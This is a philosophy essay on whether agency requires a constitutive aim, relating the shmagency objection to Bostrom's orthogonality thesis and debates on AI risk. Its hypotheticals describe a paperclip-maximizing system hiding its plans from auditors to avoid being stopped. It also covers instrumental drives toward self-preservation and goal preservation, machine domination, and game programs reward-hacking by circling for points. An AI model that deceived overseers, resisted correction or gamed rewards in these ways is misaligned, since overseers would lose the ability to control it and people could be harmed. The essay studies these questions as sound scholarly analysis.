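Constitutivism depends on the claim that everyone who acts shares a certain aim, and this claim could be false. There might be beings, perhaps including machines, that make plans, carry them out and argue about them without having that aim.

### Thin agency and rich agency

Ferrero argues that nobody can ask whether to be an agent without exercising agency. Evan Tiffany argued in 2012 that asking takes very little agency. The questioner may have to be able to act for reasons, but she needn't be committed to the categorical imperative, as Korsgaard's agents are. Tiffany accuses constitutivists of equivocating, because the agency they call inescapable is minimal and could support only very weak norms, while the agency from which they derive strong norms is much richer and people can escape it.

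Olof Leffler is a critic of constitutivism, but in *New Shmagency Worries* he replies that this charge begs the question, because Korsgaard doesn't recognize a thin kind of human agency that people could fall back on. She can allow that animals act in some other way, but Tiffany needs an argument that people can too.

Leffler is right that Tiffany can't assume that Korsgaard's theory is false. But constitutivists still need an argument that it is true, and Ferrero's argument doesn't establish that.

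### Martians who make plans

In his own objection, Leffler grants Korsgaard her theory of agency and considers beings who don't fit it, whom he calls sophisticated shmagents. They are intelligent and knowledgeable, appear to deliberate, and can explain what they did when asked. His Martians do all this with beliefs and desires alone. For instance, a Martian who wants water and believes there is ice at the pole will set off for the pole, and nothing in its psychology involves universal principles. His Saturnians don't have separate beliefs and desires but "besires", single states that both represent the world and push them to behave in certain ways.

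Korsgaard's theory implies that these beings are not agents and have no reasons. Leffler thinks they do have reasons, because what philosophers generally believe about reasons seems to be true in their case too. For example, their reasons depend on ordinary facts, such as what hurts, and some weigh more than others. If the journey to the pole would be painful, the Martian counts the pain against going, but gives its thirst more weight and goes. Constitutivists could call these considerations "shmeasons", but Leffler answers that shmeasons play the same role as reasons, so they need the same explanation. He concludes that if constitutivism can't explain Martian reasons, it is probably wrong about human ones too.

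Korsgaard could deny that such Martians are possible. She might say that once a Martian weighs thirst against pain, it has stood back from both desires and needs a principle for choosing between them. Leffler thinks it would take a lot of argument to show that having beliefs and desires commits anyone to the categorical imperative. Even if the Martian needs a principle, it could consistently follow "do whatever best satisfies my desires".

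A better answer is that the Martians' reasons may not be of the relevant kind. Leffler is concerned with reasons that have normative force, by which he means that nobody can legitimately ignore them just because they want something else. But his description shows only that certain facts seem relevant to the Martian when it decides what to do, and he concedes in a footnote that some readers may find this force fairly weak. Someone who thinks nobody has reasons with normative force could accept everything he says about Martian psychology. So although the Martians are a good example of deliberation without Korsgaard's principle, they are a less convincing example of beings who have such reasons.

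Constitutivists could also accept that Martians have reasons. As Leffler reads Paakkunainen's *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism*, features of agency can ground reasons even for someone who lacks those features.

Leffler (2024), in *Rationality, Shmationality*, extends the shmagency objection to norms of coherence, such as the norm that agents should intend the means they believe necessary to their ends.

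### A planner without the aim

Leffler's Martians resemble machines that Nick Bostrom had already imagined. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) describes artificial minds whose only final goal, meaning the only goal they pursue for its own sake, is to count grains of sand or to make as many paperclips as possible. His orthogonality thesis is that almost any degree of intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal.

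Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He distinguishes this from rationality, which some philosophers take to require more. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will come on a Tuesday. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over a pinprick on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be a brilliant planner. Bostrom argues similarly that even if there are moral facts that motivate everyone who fully understands them, a system might plan superbly and lack whatever it takes to understand them.

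The thesis is about what is possible, and Bostrom doesn't claim that it would be easy to give a system whatever goal one likes. He also allows for some exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent system with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom doesn't discuss shmagents. Whether constitutivism conflicts with his thesis depends on what constitutivists say about the aim they attribute to agents. Call that aim A. They might make any of these claims:

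- Everything that counts as an agent, in the constitutivist's sense, has A.
- Everything that can plan and achieve goals has A.
- Everything that can plan and achieve goals ought to have A.

Only the claim that all planners have A can contradict the orthogonality thesis, and only if having A rules out some final goals. The claim that agents have A by definition can't contradict it, because some planners may not be agents, and neither can the claim that planners ought to have A, because some may still lack it.

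Suppose a company builds a system whose only aim is to make paperclips. It forecasts the price of steel, takes out loans and hides its plans from the auditors, who would otherwise stop it. A follower of Korsgaard examines the system, finds that it isn't committed to the categorical imperative, and concludes that it isn't an agent and that everything it does is a shmaction. The next morning the system buys up the town's steel, as it would have if she had called it an agent. Her classification doesn't help the auditors predict what it will do.

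Whether the system counts as an agent could still matter to ethics. Silverstein holds that only beings who can act for reasons have any reasons. If the system isn't an agent, he seems committed to saying it has no reason to leave the steel alone. A realist like Enoch could say it does have one. This is awkward for constitutivists, who wanted to explain reasons that nobody could escape by having unusual desires.

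Wright and Sparks (2023), in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, make a similar claim about the word "intelligent". They object to designing machines that only find efficient means to the objectives people give them. They also think it isn't enough for a machine to work out what people want, since people can want bad things. They say a machine that doesn't do what there is good reason to do "isn't really an intelligent machine", however sophisticated it is. Their conference abstract doesn't mention shmagents, but a shmagent could reply that such a machine is "shmintelligent" instead, and will forecast steel prices just as well. Their proposal is more persuasive as advice to engineers. If Bostrom is right, a machine won't necessarily start responding to good reasons as it gets better at planning, so anyone who wants it to respond to them has to design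 it that way.

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues that today's large language models are instruments and can't be agents. According to Sarma, an agent must treat some boundaries as non-negotiable and be able to stop at them even when continuing has a higher expected value. But developers train language models on human feedback, and this training compresses accuracy, politeness, safety and everything else into a single score. Sarma infers that the model can only trade these values off against one another.

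That inference is doubtful, because a score used in training needn't guide the finished model's decisions. A language model doesn't normally consult the score when it answers a question, and training on a single score could in principle produce a model that refuses certain requests whatever else is at stake. Evolution favoured reproductive success, yet it produced some people who would never betray a friend. And if Sarma is right, language models aren't agents, but they may still be able to plan. Sarma adds that denying that norms have any basis is self-defeating, because anyone who denies this appeals to norms in doing so. This resembles Ferrero's argument about agency. It may be a problem for a philosopher who denies that there are norms, but it doesn't show that a machine must have certain aims if the machine makes no such denial.

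### Could planning require an aim?

Constitutivists could argue that nothing can plan well without the aim A. That would be a substantive claim about minds rather than a dispute about words, and its plausibility depends on what A is.

Korsgaard's moral law is a poor candidate for an aim that every capable being must have. The paperclip system can pursue its goal consistently, and it is hard to see which of its plans would fail because it didn't will a law for everyone. Velleman's aim of self-understanding is a better candidate, because a long plan depends on what the planner will do later. Ordering steel in March is pointless unless the system can expect to run the machines in April, so it needs to predict its own behaviour fairly accurately.

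Velleman needs more than accurate self-prediction, though. He thinks agents are disposed to do things because those things make sense to them. A traditional chess program plans ahead on the assumption that it will choose the best move it can find at each later turn. The assumption is correct because programmers built the program to choose such moves, not because it has a drive to be intelligible to itself. A more general planner would need to know much more about itself, but it might seek that knowledge only as a means to its other aims.

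Even if all planners did aim at self-understanding, this would rule out very few final goals. Just as murder could make sense coming from Allen, buying every ton of steel in the county would make sense coming from a system whose only final goal is paperclips. The more plausible it is that every planner has a particular aim, the less we seem able to infer from that aim about what a planner will do.

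Bostrom does expect many capable systems to protect themselves and their final goals, but for a different reason. A system is more likely to achieve its final goal, whatever that is, if it continues to exist and keeps that goal. These aims are useful to most planners, but they aren't part of what planning is. Software that can copy itself may not need to preserve any particular copy, and a system might adopt a new final goal of keeping its promises so that others will trust it. Katsafanas's test requires a constitutive aim to be present in every instance of the activity, so aims with such exceptions fail it.

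### Smith's ideal agent

Michael Smith tries to derive moral reasons from agency without claiming that all agents have moral aims. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) counts anything as an agent if its desires and its beliefs about means explain its behaviour, so kangaroos and great white sharks qualify. But he thinks that "agent", like "parasite", implies a standard for being a good one. Just as a good parasite succeeds in feeding off its host, an ideal agent does what it has most reason to do, and would still do so if its circumstances were different.

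Smith argues that an agent with coherent desires, knowledge of how to satisfy them and enough self-control to act on them could still fail, because its present desires might lead it to undermine its later plans and other agents might get in its way. He therefore adds that an ideal agent wants everyone to have the abilities and knowledge they need to get what they want, and wants not to interfere with anyone's use of them unless that person is interfering with others. He also assumes that ideal agents live among other ideal agents, so that each can rely on the rest. He concludes that any agent able to understand that ignoring a reason leaves it open to criticism has reasons to help and not to interfere, whatever else it wants.

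An ordinary agent may lack both desires. Smith would say that such an agent is open to criticism but is still an agent. His theory is therefore compatible with Bostrom's thesis, and the paperclip system could be an agent that ought to help people but doesn't.

A powerful machine also raises a problem for Smith's argument, although he isn't writing about machines. He considers agents who protect their plans by dominating everyone else, and objects that this would stop working if they were weaker. This is a good objection to domination among human beings, since few people are much stronger than everyone around them. But domination might work very reliably for a machine vastly more powerful than anyone else.

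In *Constitutivism on rabbits hats and holy grails* (2020), Enoch criticizes an earlier version of Smith's theory. He grants that Smith may be better placed than earlier constitutivists to answer objections, but argues that the theory is still constitutivist and is vulnerable to the shmagency objection. Smith's comparison with parasites helps to show why. A man who learns that he would make a poor parasite has no reason to improve, and Smith has to explain why learning that he is a poor agent should trouble him more.

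Leffler asks why anyone should care what their ideal self would advise, rather than a "shmideal" self who is merely good enough, as a knife can cut bread without being perfectly sharp. He imagines a version of himself who prefers lasagne to macaroni cheese, macaroni cheese to carbonara, and carbonara to lasagne. These preferences are incoherent, but they do no harm because he always prefers spaghetti bolognese to all three. Smith's 2024 paper suggests the answer that this adviser would have trouble choosing if the bolognese ran out, whereas an ideal agent is ready for every contingency. That explains why the adviser falls short of the ideal, but it doesn't explain why anyone should care about the ideal.

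### Would a more intelligent system revise its goals?

Some critics of the argument for AI risk also make a charge of equivocation, similar to Tiffany's but about the word "intelligence" rather than "agency". Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the argument from two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second, the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They think a system would need general intelligence to escape human control, and that anything with general intelligence could reflect on its goals and revise them, as people do. They take the orthogonality thesis to be true only of instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal. If so, the premises don't support the conclusion that AI could wipe out humanity.

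Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary successor to the Go program AlphaGo. The argument for AI risk assumes that this system could realize it can't win if someone switches it off. They say the argument also assumes that the system could never think some things matter more than winning. If the system can think beyond the game about being switched off, they see no good reason why it couldn't also question how much winning matters.

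Perhaps it wouldn't stop there, but thinking about a goal is different from changing it. In another of their examples, an adult playing chess with a child decides that the point is for both of them to have fun, and lets the child win. She can decide this because she already cares about the child. If she cared only about winning, the same thought wouldn't obviously give her a motive to lose.

Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), makes essentially this reply. A superintelligence might write excellent papers on ethics and still want only paperclips. It would have no motive to revise its goal, because revising it would usually lead to fewer paperclips. People do sometimes change their final goals, but Dung suggests that the truly final ones may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. This isn't very convincing, since hunger strikers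 override such a drive for a cause. His other suggestion, that machines may differ from people in this respect, is safer.

Müller and Cannon anticipate that someone might separate moral insight from moral motivation, but they think doing so needs a defence. Philosophers in Kant's tradition hold that anyone who really knows what is right is moved to do it. Dung considers an argument from Olle Häggström that uses a similar idea. Suppose that there are objective moral truths, that a superintelligence would know them, and that nobody can sincerely judge that they ought to do something without being moved to do it. A superintelligence would then be moved to act morally. In a 2020 survey, about 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards the view that moral judgement is tied to motivation.

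Dung answers that the tie to motivation concerns what counts as a sincere moral judgement. If a machine says killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, the view implies only that the machine never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, which, as Dung notes, is no comfort. Dung doesn't mention shmagents, but a shmagent would say much the same about being denied the name "agent".

Dung thinks that to refute the orthogonality thesis, critics must show that a system can't have or learn certain abilities unless it has particular final goals. He finds some evidence against such a requirement in reinforcement learning, which trains systems to collect as much reward as possible. Developers can reward almost anything, and some game-playing programs have learned to pile up points by going round in circles instead of playing as intended. Dung leaves open whether the much broader abilities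 of a superintelligence could also come from training on almost any reward. His evidence also depends on the assumption that a system's goal is whatever its training rewarded.

*Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas* (Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests, on a small scale, whether one model can take on different values. The researchers started with a version of the language model Mistral 7B that they had trained only to be helpful. From it they trained four versions on 1,000 examples each. Half the examples were ordinary helpful answers, and half were answers to harmful requests that another model had revised to fit a written set of principles. The four sets of principles were consequentialist, Kantian, virtue-based and subordinate to human authority. When asked whether it would endorse various ethical statements, each version took on the outlook expected from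 its principles. Eight more versions, whose harmful requests involved only harassment or only illegal activity, did so too, though some sets of principles carried over to new cases better than others.

The same starting model can therefore acquire quite different professed values from a fairly small amount of training. But all four outlooks came from human moral thought, and endorsing a statement is much easier than pursuing a goal. The experiment counts against the idea that a model's abilities determine its ethical outlook, but it doesn't test whether a very capable planner could care only about making paperclips.
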